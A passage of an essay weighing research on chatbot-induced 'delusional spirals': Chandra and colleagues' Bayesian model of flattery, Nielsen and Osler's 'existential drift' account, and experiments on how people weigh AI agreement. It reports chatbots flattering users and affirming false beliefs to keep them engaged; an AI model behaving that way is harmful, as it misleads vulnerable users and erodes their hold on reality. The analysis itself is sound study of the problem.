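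The ideal user has no feelings about the chatbot either. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) argues that companies increasingly give AI systems human traits and personalise them to keep people engaged, which turns a tool into an active social partner. A Bayesian model could represent part of this as too much trust in the chatbot and too little in its critics. Nielsen and Osler think that any account in terms of beliefs misses something more basic, which they call "existential drift". A person's sense of what is real and ordinary gradually changes because something that seems like another person keeps affirming it. The person may feel that they still share a world with somebody, and so not notice that they are losing touch with everyone else. Nielsen and Osler call parts of this account speculative and expect that psychosis would also require some predisposition. If they are right, 99% confidence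 in a false claim is a poor measure of what happened to people like Torres.

### What the defenders can reply

The models' defenders can give up the upper limit and keep their main result, that flattery can be enough to cause spirals. Chandra and colleagues left loneliness and wishes out of their model, so flattery alone must explain the extra spirals. They say they study a "narrow question" about belief, and that real cases often involve other symptoms, such as spending excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawing from other people. The main result doesn't depend on whether most people are more cautious than the naive user. But that question matters for anyone who reads the simulated rates as a minimum for the public, and the experiments on AI advice don't support that reading.

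The defenders also point out that delusional spirals are rare among chatbot users, so the average participant's habits may reveal little about the users who fall into them. A habit of giving little weight to agreement protects only the people who have it, and Kovach and colleagues' participants varied widely. About 8.5% never changed an answer in 160 rounds, while about a third updated more like the Bayesian formula than like the flexible inertial rule.
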